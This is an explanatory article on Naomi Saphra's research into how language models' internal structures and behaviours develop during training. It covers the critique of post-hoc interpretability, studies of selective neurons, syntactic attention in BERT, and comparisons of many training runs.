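# Naomi Saphra on training dynamics as a way to understand language models

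## The argument that a model's history explains it

Naomi Saphra is a computer scientist who studies training dynamics, or how a language model's behavior and internal structure change during training. Most researchers who try to explain language models examine them after training. Saphra holds that an explanation must also cover how the model developed, much as biologists need evolution to explain an animal.

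Saphra began this work at the University of Edinburgh, completing a thesis called *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* under Adam Lopez in 2021, according to Saphra's CV. Saphra then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Kyunghyun Cho at New York University. According to John (2026), in *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*, Saphra joined the first group of research fellows at Harvard's Kempner Institute in 2023 and left for an assistant professorship at Boston University on July 1, 2026.

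In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra gave two reasons for choosing the topic. The first came from training networks on messy social media text as an undergraduate. An obvious approach is to start with more regular text, such as the Wall Street Journal, and switch later, but starting with easier text turns out to do harm at scale. Saphra concluded that early events in training sometimes matter a great deal and sometimes, surprisingly, hardly at all. The second reason was a neurological disease that left Saphra unable to type or write by hand at the start of the PhD. Saphra had to dictate code and could not win a race to publish, so it made sense to choose a subject that almost nobody else was working on.

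### Training, and what researchers do afterwards

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. At each step of training the network receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then computes the loss, the error that training reduces. For one word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next: certainty in the right word gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Calculus supplies the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the program moves every weight a little way downhill:

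new weight = old weight − step size × slope

This procedure is called gradient descent, or *stochastic* gradient descent when each step uses a small random batch of text. Nobody designs the internal structure that results. Developers can save the weights at any moment, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, and a number called the random seed determines both. Training with a different seed produces different weights, even if everything else stays the same.

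Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside such a network. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reviews their main tools. A probe is a simple test of whether information, such as a word's grammatical role, can be read from the network's internal activity. Attention maps show which other words the network draws on when it processes a given one. Some researchers look for single neurons that respond to one thing, such as positive sentiment, and others look for circuits, groups of parts that together reproduce the model's performance on a narrow task. Many also intervene, for instance by setting a neuron's activity to zero, which they call ablation.

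Nearly all of this work is post-hoc analysis, the study of a finished model without reference to how it was trained. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) presents the historical aim of Anthropic's interpretability team in these terms, as decomposing the model into components and describing how they interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Saphra co-wrote, says that most interpretability research still treats the trained model as static.

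### "Interpretability Creationism"

Saphra called that habit "interpretability creationism" in a 2023 essay of the same name in The Gradient, an online magazine. The essay opens with the example of the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird who found a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honored by the chance to show Christian hospitality, and fed the cuckoo chick more eagerly than its own. After Darwin, people saw the same behavior as a parasite exploiting its host. Before then, they had no account of how the behavior arose, so they could not tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis.

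Researchers who study language models also tell pleasing stories, which Saphra compares to "How the Leopard Got His Spots". Someone finds an attention pattern that lines up with grammar, or a neuron that responds to one category, and proposes that the model relies on it. One of Saphra's examples involves syntax trees, the diagrams linguists use to show how words group into phrases. In some models, words that are close together on the tree also have similar internal representations, so the model seems to group words by grammar. But in "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" are neighbors on the tree and also often occur together, while "uncle" and "football" are neither. Co-occurrence alone could therefore produce the pattern. Saphra uses evidence from training to choose between these explanations. Early in training, models encode mostly local information, and they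 learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. This makes the grammatical explanation more credible but does not prove it.

Saphra takes from biology four ways in which a visible structure can mislead a researcher or inform one:

- It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It had a function earlier and has since lost it.
- It may depend on an earlier structure, as a complex eye depends on prior light sensing. The order of appearance is then informative in itself.
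- It may compete with another structure. An animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on sight, and its vision loses acuity.
- It may be a side effect that never did anything, as with the junk DNA that makes up most of the genome.

The earlier version on Saphra's website makes the same case but doesn't mention competition. On this view, leftover structures are to be expected because early and late training differ so much. Language models first behave like n-gram models, which predict from counts of short word sequences, and show subtler linguistic patterns only later. A structure that helped early in training can remain after that stage ends.

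The essay ends by proposing that researchers run any analysis of a trained model on several intermediate checkpoints as well, and ask whether the behavior changes and whether the explanation still makes sense. Saphra had done this with clusters of fine-tuned text classifiers, to rule out that one cluster was an earlier stage of another. The essay's claim that this adds "very little overhead" is optimistic. Public collections such as MultiBERTs and Pythia include checkpoints, but Saphra told Quanta that companies rarely share theirs. Barez and colleagues also point out that a model's internal coordinates shift during training, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint degrades at another, and researchers first have to establish which features correspond across checkpoints.

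### How a model works, and why it works that way

Saphra put the argument more briefly in 2025, telling Quanta that most interpretability research examines how a model works, "while I'm trying to figure out why it works that ..." Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that becomes active just before the model produces French, and that increasing its activity yields more French. This explains how the model produces French but not why it developed such a neuron, which Saphra thinks one needs to know to predict the model's future behavior. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper that Saphra co-authored, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) also ask why a model developed a behavior.

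Asking why a model has a particular structure can be a historical question about what in training produced it, or a functional question about what it does for the model now. The tailbone shows that the two answers can differ. Much of the disagreement over Saphra's argument is about how much answering the historical question helps answer the functional one. The best-studied test case comes from image classifiers.

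### The case of class-selective neurons

A class-selective neuron responds strongly to one category of image, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. Researchers measure this with an index. Let *a* be the neuron's average activity for its favorite class and *b* its average activity for all the others:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for other images scores 0.8, while one that responds equally to everything scores 0. High-scoring neurons are easy to find and describe, and one might naturally suppose that a classifier needs them.

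Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a penalty on selectivity to the loss, so that training discouraged such neurons from forming. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each strength of the penalty. With ResNet18, a standard image network, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. They also checked that the network had not spread the same selectivity over combinations of neurons. A related network showed no gain on CIFAR10, but they could reduce its selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of roughly two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

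In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why these neurons form at all. They followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs, or passes over the ImageNet dataset. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first epoch. It fell again within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block of layers. The researchers then strongly penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Networks penalized from the beginning did markedly worse and had still not caught up after 60 epochs under the penalty. When the penalty began at any point from epoch 1 to epoch 5, accuracy was close to normal. The early layers' selective neurons therefore seem to help at the start and matter little afterwards, and Ranadive and colleagues call the ones that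 remain vestigial. They guess that early in training a network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so later layers can use crude class signals directly from earlier ones.

The apparent conflict between the two papers probably comes mostly from the strength of the penalties. Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity throughout training and sometimes saw gains, but the gains came from mild penalties and disappeared with stronger ones. Ranadive and colleagues also saw no harm from a mild penalty, whenever it began.

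Some results complicate the view that selectivity is useful early in training and useless later. Even in the first epochs, removing selective neurons from the early and middle layers did less damage than removing random neurons, though it did more damage than it did later. When Ranadive and colleagues lifted the strong penalty on selectivity after four epochs, the network had recovered by epoch 20, so early selectivity seems helpful but not essential. Increasing selectivity in the early epochs also hurt performance. They interpret this as a sign that training produces roughly the right amount of selectivity without intervention, but any strong extra pressure at the start might also disrupt learning.

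Saphra's summary goes further than these results. In the Quanta interview, Saphra said that preventing selective neurons from developing improves a model's performance, and Biderman and colleagues write that the neurons damage performance. The improvement occurred with one combination of network and dataset, under a moderate penalty that left considerable selectivity in place, so the evidence better supports calling the neurons mostly dispensable than calling them harmful.

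In a 2026 episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, *Training Is Nothing Like Learning with Naomi Saphra (Harvard)*, Saphra argued that many of the structures researchers find in trained models are vestigial. But the example of selective neurons comes from image classifiers, and Ranadive and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to networks trained on text. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 language study by Dalvi and colleagues in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

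### What editing a finished model leaves open

Saphra argues that the causal experiments researchers already run on finished models may not show what a neuron does. If switching off a neuron makes the model much worse at French, the neuron may still not be specific to French. It may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network, in which case disturbing it will break something without revealing its function.

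Leavitt and Morcos give two more specific reasons for caution. Ablation removes a neuron from a network whose other weights developed with that neuron in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron. And if several neurons do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect, so a vital function looks unimportant. Saphra's essay adds that an edit can push the network into internal states that never occurred in training, where erratic behavior is likely anyway and may be mistaken for a finding. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes similar problems in its list of common gaps between evidence and claim. An effect on the tested prompts does not establish a general role, and a part that suffices for some behavior may not be necessary for it.

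These are limits of particular experiments, and researchers can reduce them by removing groups of neurons together or testing on a wider range of inputs. But editing the final weights cannot reveal that a part mattered in the first epoch and then stopped mattering. Ranadive and colleagues learned this by applying the same penalty at different times during training, so the strongest evidence in this case came from intervening on training rather than observing it.

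### Objections

We can know how part of a model arose and still know little about what it does. By studying trained networks, researchers had already shown that removing class-selective neurons did little harm; a later study of training explained why those neurons were there. History can also mislead. Induction heads are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Barez and colleagues describe research in which some of these heads took on a different role later in training, in learning from examples in the prompt, so labeling them by their origin would be wrong. Saphra's list of biological cases allows for parts that have lost their function, but identifying a changed function requires examining the finished model as well as its history.

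A second difficulty concerns timing. Saphra told Quanta that if a structure is responsible for some ability, one might expect the two to arise together. But so much changes at once in early training that two things can arise together without being causally linked. A mechanism can also form before the ability it produces is visible. In some small networks it builds up gradually, well before the ability suddenly shows in test scores. Saphra concedes in the essay that causal claims "require interventions", and writes that biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for a natural experiment. In later work on the language model BERT, Saphra and colleagues did intervene, by changing when a grammatical structure formed. *Naomi on Understanding Training* (2026), a listener's notes on the podcast, also attributes to Saphra the more relaxed view that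 an internal signature that predicts behavior on unfamiliar inputs is worth having even if it is not the cause.

Saphra compares training to evolution but says plainly that the two are not the same. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, while gradient descent adjusts one set of weights along a slope. The argument does not need the two processes to match, because leftovers are plausible in a network for a separate reason: if a part has no effect on the loss, its slope is zero, and the updates leave it alone unless developers use a setting that slowly shrinks all weights. Studying training also has an advantage over studying evolution, because researchers can save a training run and repeat it with a single change, which nobody can do with the history of a species. However, the analogy cannot show that any given structure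 in a network is a leftover, like the human tailbone.

Saphra also accepts that some claims need no training history. A static model is enough to show that a neuron responds to a certain property, or that certain information is accessible inside the network. A lot of current work makes claims of this kind. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are its legible building blocks, and reports that with ordinary improvements in design, 99–100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer are easy to interpret. This could be true without contradicting Saphra's argument, because a model may barely use a neuron that is easy to interpret. Ranadive and colleagues did find, though, that selective neurons in the last layers stay important throughout training.

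## Following one training run through time

Saphra first studied training in LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Transformers, which use attention to draw on many words at once, have since replaced LSTMs in nearly all large language models. The findings are therefore now mostly of historical interest, though the approach has lasted better. In the Edinburgh thesis, Saphra studied how a network's internal representations change during training to understand how the learning process leads it to encode linguistic structure.

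### What the network learns first

Comparing the same neuron at two checkpoints means little because a model's internal coordinates shift during training. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2019) instead compared the language model with several taggers, small LSTMs they trained to predict a property of the next word rather than the word itself. One tagger predicted the word's part of speech, another a category of meaning, and another its topic, defined as which of 100 Wikipedia articles the text came from. If the language model's activity resembles that of the part-of-speech tagger, the language model probably represents parts of speech.

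They measured resemblance with a method from *SVCCA* (2017). Both networks process the same text, and the researcher records the activity of one layer in each. The method discards the directions in which activity hardly varies, then searches for a weighted combination of neurons in one network that rises and falls with a weighted combination in the other. It then finds more such pairs and averages their correlations. Because the weights are fitted to each network, it doesn't matter which neurons carry the information.

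The score can range from 0 to 1, but two language models that differed only in their random starting weights scored about 0.64, so Saphra and Lopez treated that as the ceiling. They used taggers trained on shuffled labels to set a floor. They then followed a two-layer language model through 50 passes over 227 million words of Wikipedia. In the layers that carry context, the model came to resemble the part-of-speech tagger most. Its similarity to the topic tagger was the lowest and the slowest to stabilize. The layer that represents each word without context started out very similar to the taggers' and then became less similar. Saphra and Lopez took this to mean that a network first learns simple word properties that are useful for any language task, and specializes later.

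They also tried ordinary probes, whose accuracy stayed nearly flat while the model changed a great deal. A probe with enough training examples can memorize which tag each word usually has.

The study found a clear difference in timing between part of speech and topic. The categories of meaning scored below part of speech, but without such a clear difference in timing, so Biderman and colleagues' recent summary that syntax emerges before semantics is a little too broad. The order also doesn't show that one kind of knowledge depends on another. Saphra and Lopez mention the possibility that models build meaning on top of syntax, but also the opposite possibility, that easy and frequent patterns dominate the updates and delay the learning of rarer ones.

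The tendency to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias, holds well beyond LSTMs. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, found that models with different starting weights, architectures and training data learn grammatical phenomena in a similar order. The models mostly ignore word order early on and later behave more like n-gram models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that predictions follow the statistics of longer and longer word sequences as training goes on. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that simplicity bias is really a bias toward frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in the data people collect.

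### Building long patterns on short ones

In English, "either" predicts a later "or", with a phrase in between, as in "Either Socrates is mortal or not". The next study, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020), directly tested whether an LSTM learns this rule independently of the phrase in between or builds it on a phrase it has already learned.

They generated a million-token corpus of random symbols and inserted 1,000 instances of a rule, each consisting of an opening symbol, then one of 100 phrases of fixed length, then a closing symbol. In one version of the corpus, each phrase also appeared 1,000 times outside the rule, so the network could memorize it. In the other, the phrases appeared only inside the rule.

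Networks that knew the phrases learned to predict the closing symbol sooner, but they failed when tested on new phrases. The other networks learned a rule that worked with any phrase.

There is a duller explanation for the speed. During training, the error signal from the closing symbol has to travel back through the phrase to reach the opening symbol, and surprising symbols along the way produce large errors of their own that drown it out. A memorized phrase causes less interference even if the network builds nothing on it. So Saphra and Lopez also measured how far the network mixed the opening symbol and the phrase together, using an existing technique that estimates what each part of the input contributes to the network's state:

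interdependence = size of (joint contribution − sum of separate contributions) / size of joint contribution

Interdependence is 0 if the two contributions add up. It should be higher for an idiom such as "piece of cake" than for "slice of cake", whose meaning comes from its separate words. In the networks that knew the phrases, interdependence between the opening symbol and the phrase was much higher and grew during training. The phrase was not a good clue by itself, since it mostly occurred outside the rule. These results are fairly good evidence that the networks were building the long pattern out of the short one. But the phrases were familiar only through rote repetition, and Saphra and Lopez caution that natural language is predictable in other ways.

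### A sudden change in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, moved the research program to transformers and combined observation with intervention. They studied BERT, a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next word.

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each of which produces an attention map. Earlier researchers had noticed that some heads in BERT specialize in grammar. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may connect "nests" to "ugly" (its adjective) and another to "builds" (its verb). Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they find the word that a head connects most strongly to a given word, and treat it as the head's prediction of the given word's parent in the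 syntax tree. They pick the best head for each grammatical relation and calculate the share of correct predictions.

They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a test of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

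To date a sudden change, Chen and colleagues look for the moment when a measurement *f* speeds up most:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The first bracket is the change over the next Δ steps and the second is the change over the last Δ steps. Here is an invented series of scores, with Δ = 5,000:

| Training step | Score (invented) | Next change − last change |
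|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | – |
| 15,000 | 22 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 20,000 | 24 | 36 − 2 = 34 |
| 25,000 | 60 | 6 − 36 = −30 |
| 30,000 | 66 | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| 35,000 | 67 | – |

The break is at step 20,000, just before the jump. For a quantity that falls, such as loss, one would flip the signs. The formula always returns a point, even for a gently curving line, so it can date a breakthrough but can't establish that there was one. Establishing that requires looking at the size of the jump.

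In every BERT run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this period, the attention structure inside the model appeared abruptly, a change Chen and colleagues call the structure onset. The structure then leveled off while the loss kept falling. The model's behavior changed shortly after the structure onset, when BLiMP scores began to rise sharply (the capabilities onset).

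### Changing when the structure forms

The sequence alone doesn't show that the structure caused the ability. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words. The sum covers all pairs of words that the syntax tree links directly, and γ is the strongest attention that any head places between the two. A positive λ makes this attention costly and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. In some runs, they suppressed the structure only at the beginning and then set λ to 0. These are the averages over three seeds:

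| Training condition | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared, and grammar scores stayed lower. But the loss had a separate, earlier sharp drop at around 6,000 steps, and for a while these models did better than the normal ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure competes with another strategy, which they think relies on the general content of a longer stretch of text, because the suppressed models first improved at using long contexts and paid less attention to the nearest words.

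This would be a case of simplicity bias doing harm, where a simple, easily interpreted structure forms early and crowds out something else useful. Brief suppression lowered the loss at 100,000 steps from 1.77 to 1.75. However, this suppression period was chosen from several because it gave the lowest loss at that point, which tends to exaggerate the benefit, and the difference in grammar scores was not significant. By 300,000 steps the improvement in loss had disappeared. The competition seems to have affected how fast the model learned more than how good it became, although the briefly suppressed models' predictions still differed from those of normal models by more than normal models' predictions differ from each other.

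The poor results from promoting the structure are also weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because any strong extra pressure may disrupt learning, as with the selective neurons.

The results also depended on when Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty. If they lifted it well before the alternative strategy's onset, the attention structure still formed, and did so sooner. If they lifted it long afterwards, the usual spike never came. Lifting it during the onset produced the worst models on every measure, which suggests that changing training conditions is especially risky in the middle of a breakthrough.

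### Is the structure necessary for grammar?

Chen and colleagues' claim that syntactic attention structure is necessary for the development of grammatical capabilities is too strong if taken literally. Models trained under the penalty throughout still scored 0.67, well above chance, and they also write that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of these capabilities. But the deficit did not shrink with more training. It was 0.07 at 100,000 steps and 0.13 at 300,000, though with three seeds and standard errors of 0.05 the increase may be noise.

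More structure does not mean better grammar either. Promoting it left the 100,000-step score unchanged at 0.74, and across 25 BERT models that differed only in their seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the structure and either grammar scores or loss. This could be consistent with the suppression results if a model needs a certain amount of the structure and every normally trained model has more than that, so the remaining differences don't matter. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar, because in the models with promoted structure, grammar scores took off before the structure had finished forming. In her 2024 talk *Misleading Endpoints*, Angelica Chen used the missing correlation as an example of how the end of training can mislead, since the structure looks irrelevant in finished models but had a causal role early on.

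A harder problem is that the penalty may suppress more than the structure. Grammatically linked words tend to be close together and informative about each other, so a model that avoids attending between them may lose other useful information too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause could be a closely related pattern, but reply that their penalty is narrowly targeted and that however they shifted the structure onset, the capabilities onset came after it. This is good evidence for some link, but it would not distinguish the structure from anything else that the penalty delays equally. One could test this by penalizing attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked.

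The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that BERT needs this structure, or something else the same penalty disrupts, for its sudden improvement in grammar and its normal performance. No one could have learned this from the 25 finished models, where the structure appeared not to matter.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

A different objection is that the suddenness may not be real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the metric a researcher chooses. Suppose a model must get ten symbols in a row exactly right. If its chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of a perfect answer seems to jump, from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

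Schaeffer and colleagues raised their concern about models of increasing size, but it also applies to a single model during training. BLiMP accuracy has a threshold because each pair counts as right or wrong, and the measure of attention structure has one too. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without thresholds, using the actual attention weight on the correct word and, for grammar, p / (p + q), where p and q are the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Both onsets remained clear. To check whether the model's weights had just been changing faster at that point, they also plotted the scores against the distance the weights had traveled instead of the number of steps, and the jumps were still there.

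A continuous score can still exaggerate a jump. The ratio p / (p + q) is an S-shaped function of the difference between the log probabilities, so a steady increase in that difference can look like a sudden rise. The loss is better evidence of a real jump because it has no threshold or S-shaped curve, and it also fell abruptly. Chen and colleagues concede, however, that the breakthroughs might vanish with a different architecture or optimizer settings.

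Evidence from other models is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and found that performance rose sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy or by continuous metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a good reason to check each claimed breakthrough with a continuous measure, but it doesn't rule breakthroughs out.

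### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth curve

Most loss curves show no drop as dramatic as BERT's, but the models may still be learning in jumps. If a model acquires many skills, each suddenly but at different times, its average loss will fall smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) try to recover the separate jumps without deciding in advance which skills to look for.

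Their method, called POLCA, splits the loss in two ways. It follows each predicted token (a word or piece of a word) separately, and it also divides the movement of the weights into separate directions, because one prediction may depend on several skills. At regular intervals during training, it adds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out anything that earlier directions already cover. It then credits part of each change in loss to each direction:

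change credited to a direction ≈ slope of the loss along it × distance moved along it + a correction for curvature

If the slope of one token's loss along a direction is −2 and the weights move 0.1 in that direction, the credit is about −0.2. Adding up these credits over time gives a loss curve for every token and direction. An algorithm then groups tokens whose curves change at similar times, on the assumption that those tokens rely on the same skill.

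Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, where they knew which skills to expect. Ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not reveal carrying, which means adding a 1 from the previous column. In POLCA's best group, 97.3% of tokens involved a carry, compared with 51.4% in the best group from the ordinary curves. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because POLCA's best group could come from any of up to 50 directions, whereas there was only one set of ordinary loss curves. But an older method that attributes changes in loss to individual weights reached only 79.2% using the 50 largest weights.

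Random directions still reached 90.2%, so the choice of directions matters less for this result than one might expect. It matters more for finding late breakthroughs. After step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough, compared with 3.1% for random directions and none for the ordinary loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues date breakthroughs with the same break formula as the BERT study and count a group if its average date falls after step 1,000. This criterion tests only whether the largest acceleration came late, so the percentages alone don't show how abrupt the changes were.

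They then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss for appositives (phrases that rename a noun, as in "Paris, the capital") moved opposite to the loss for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. The model may have been learning to tell them apart, with progress on one briefly making it worse at the other.

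The skills found in Wikipedia text can't be checked against known answers, as those in addition can. The researchers chose the final labels partly by hand, and their automatic labels could only describe parts of speech, so the method may have found other skills that they had no way to name. They also did not intervene on these skills, as Chen and colleagues did with attention structure. Extending the work to large models will be difficult because POLCA needs frequent checkpoints. Even the public BERT checkpoints were too far apart for Chen and colleagues to see exactly when the attention structure appeared.

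## Comparing many training runs

Saphra's second method is to train the same model many times, changing only the random seed or the data, and check which internal structures go with which behavior. If a researcher finds a grammatical attention pattern in one model that is good at grammar, the pattern may be unrelated to the ability. With a hundred models, some with the pattern and some without, the researcher can count how often the pattern and the ability occur together, then test the connection on models left out of the count. If only the seed differs, differences in architecture or data can't explain the result.

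Comparing training runs can't show that a structure causes a behavior, because changing the seed changes the whole network, and something else in it may produce both. It can also miss causes. For example, a comparison of finished BERT models may have missed the effect of syntactic attention structure.

Training so many models is expensive, so researchers share collections of them. The MultiBERTs, which Saphra helped create, are 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, with intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs. Pythia is a suite of next-word predictors ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), with one run and 154 checkpoints per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which Saphra also worked on, added nine runs at each of five Pythia sizes up to 410 million parameters, or about 7,000 new checkpoints.

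### Two clusters of text classifiers

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal, Saphra and colleagues compared models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on one task, from the same pretrained BERT. The main task was MNLI, in which a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. The 100 MNLI models differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

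To see how two models are related, one can average their weights in different proportions and measure the loss of each mixture:

θ(α) = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the full sets of weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. This traces a straight line between the two models. The barrier between them is the most by which the loss along the line exceeds what one would get by averaging the two models' losses in the same proportions:

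barrier = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (α L(θ_A) + (1 − α) L(θ_B))]

If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is 0.3. But the barrier can be 0 even when the loss rises between two dips. If the loss along the line goes 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, the barrier between the ends is 0, but the barrier between the two low points is 0.2. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the highest barrier between any two points on the line, which they call the convexity gap.

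They computed this gap for every pair of models, using ordinary MNLI sentences, and ran a clustering algorithm on the results, which split the models into two groups. The loss stayed low along the line between two models in the same group but tended to rise between models in different groups. Juneja and colleagues interpret the groups as separate loss basins, or regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The separation holds only along straight lines, since they also found curved paths between the groups where the loss barely changed.

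The groups also behaved differently on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. A model that relies only on shared words will wrongly predict that "The dog scared the cat" implies "The dog was scared by the cat." On pairs like this, average accuracy was 30.1% for the larger group and 9.6% for the smaller group of 12 models. On ordinary MNLI sentences, the averages were almost the same, at 84.4% and 83.9%.

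Juneja and colleagues call the better models "generalizing", but most of this larger group scored below the 50% that guessing would give on these pairs, so they also used the shortcut. The larger group did worse than the smaller one on a different test, which checks whether models accept any complete phrase from the first sentence as true (for example, taking "If the dog barked, the cat ran" to mean that the dog barked). More accurately, the larger group relied on a shortcut that requires some grasp of syntax, and the smaller group on one that ignores word order.

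The evidence from other tasks is weaker. On QQP, where models decide whether two questions are duplicates, the models again formed two clusters, but the clusters had close scores on the diagnostic test (0.436 and 0.424) and differed more clearly in their ordinary test scores. Juneja and colleagues concede that this diagnostic may not capture the real difference. On a third task, judging whether sentences are acceptable English, only one of 48 models stood apart from the rest. Models based on RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, formed no clear clusters.

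### Was one cluster an earlier stage of the other?

Juneja and colleagues checked whether the models in the smaller, weaker cluster just needed more training by computing the gaps at three stages of fine-tuning on QQP. Some models near the edge of the weaker cluster drifted toward the stronger one, but models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. So more training made most models in the weaker cluster less likely to switch.

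This is the checkpoint analysis that Saphra's essay recommends, and the answer could not have been found by studying only finished models. But it covers only QQP, where the difference in behavior was small, and fine-tuning lasted only three passes over the data. Juneja and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to predict a model's final shortcut early in training, which would be useful if it also worked on tasks like MNLI.

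### Different routes to the same result

Runs can also differ in how they reach a solution. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues, again including Saphra, did 40 training runs per task and calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates how likely a run is to move from one state to another. They used this model to map the routes that runs take through training.

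Some states are detours. Certain runs succeed without visiting them, and runs that spend more time in them learn more slowly. In one task, a small transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Some runs learned this thousands of epochs before others, and the share of time spent in each state accounted for about 98% of the variation in learning time. Hu and colleagues calculated this after the runs had finished, so it doesn't forecast how long a run will take to learn.

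All 40 runs of an image classifier, by contrast, followed a single path. When Hu and colleagues removed two standard features that stabilize training, the path split into a faster branch, where runs converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and a slower one, where they took about 7,300. They did the reverse with the addition task, adding a normalization layer and using smaller batches. The network then learned about 30 times faster, and the seed no longer made much difference. In these experiments, training was sensitive to chance because of the setup, not the task itself.

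### How data favors one rule over another

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied a case where two rules fit the training data perfectly. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb (a surface shortcut) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the correct grammatical rule). The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the shortcut turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

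The training questions were consistent with both rules. But the models also practiced copying statements, and Qin and colleagues varied only those. Some statements had center embedding, where a clause interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above. None of the 50 seeds learned the grammatical rule without such statements, but most did when all the copied statements had center embedding. The copied statements therefore affected which rule the models used for questions, presumably because center embedding makes it hard to predict verbs from nearby words alone.

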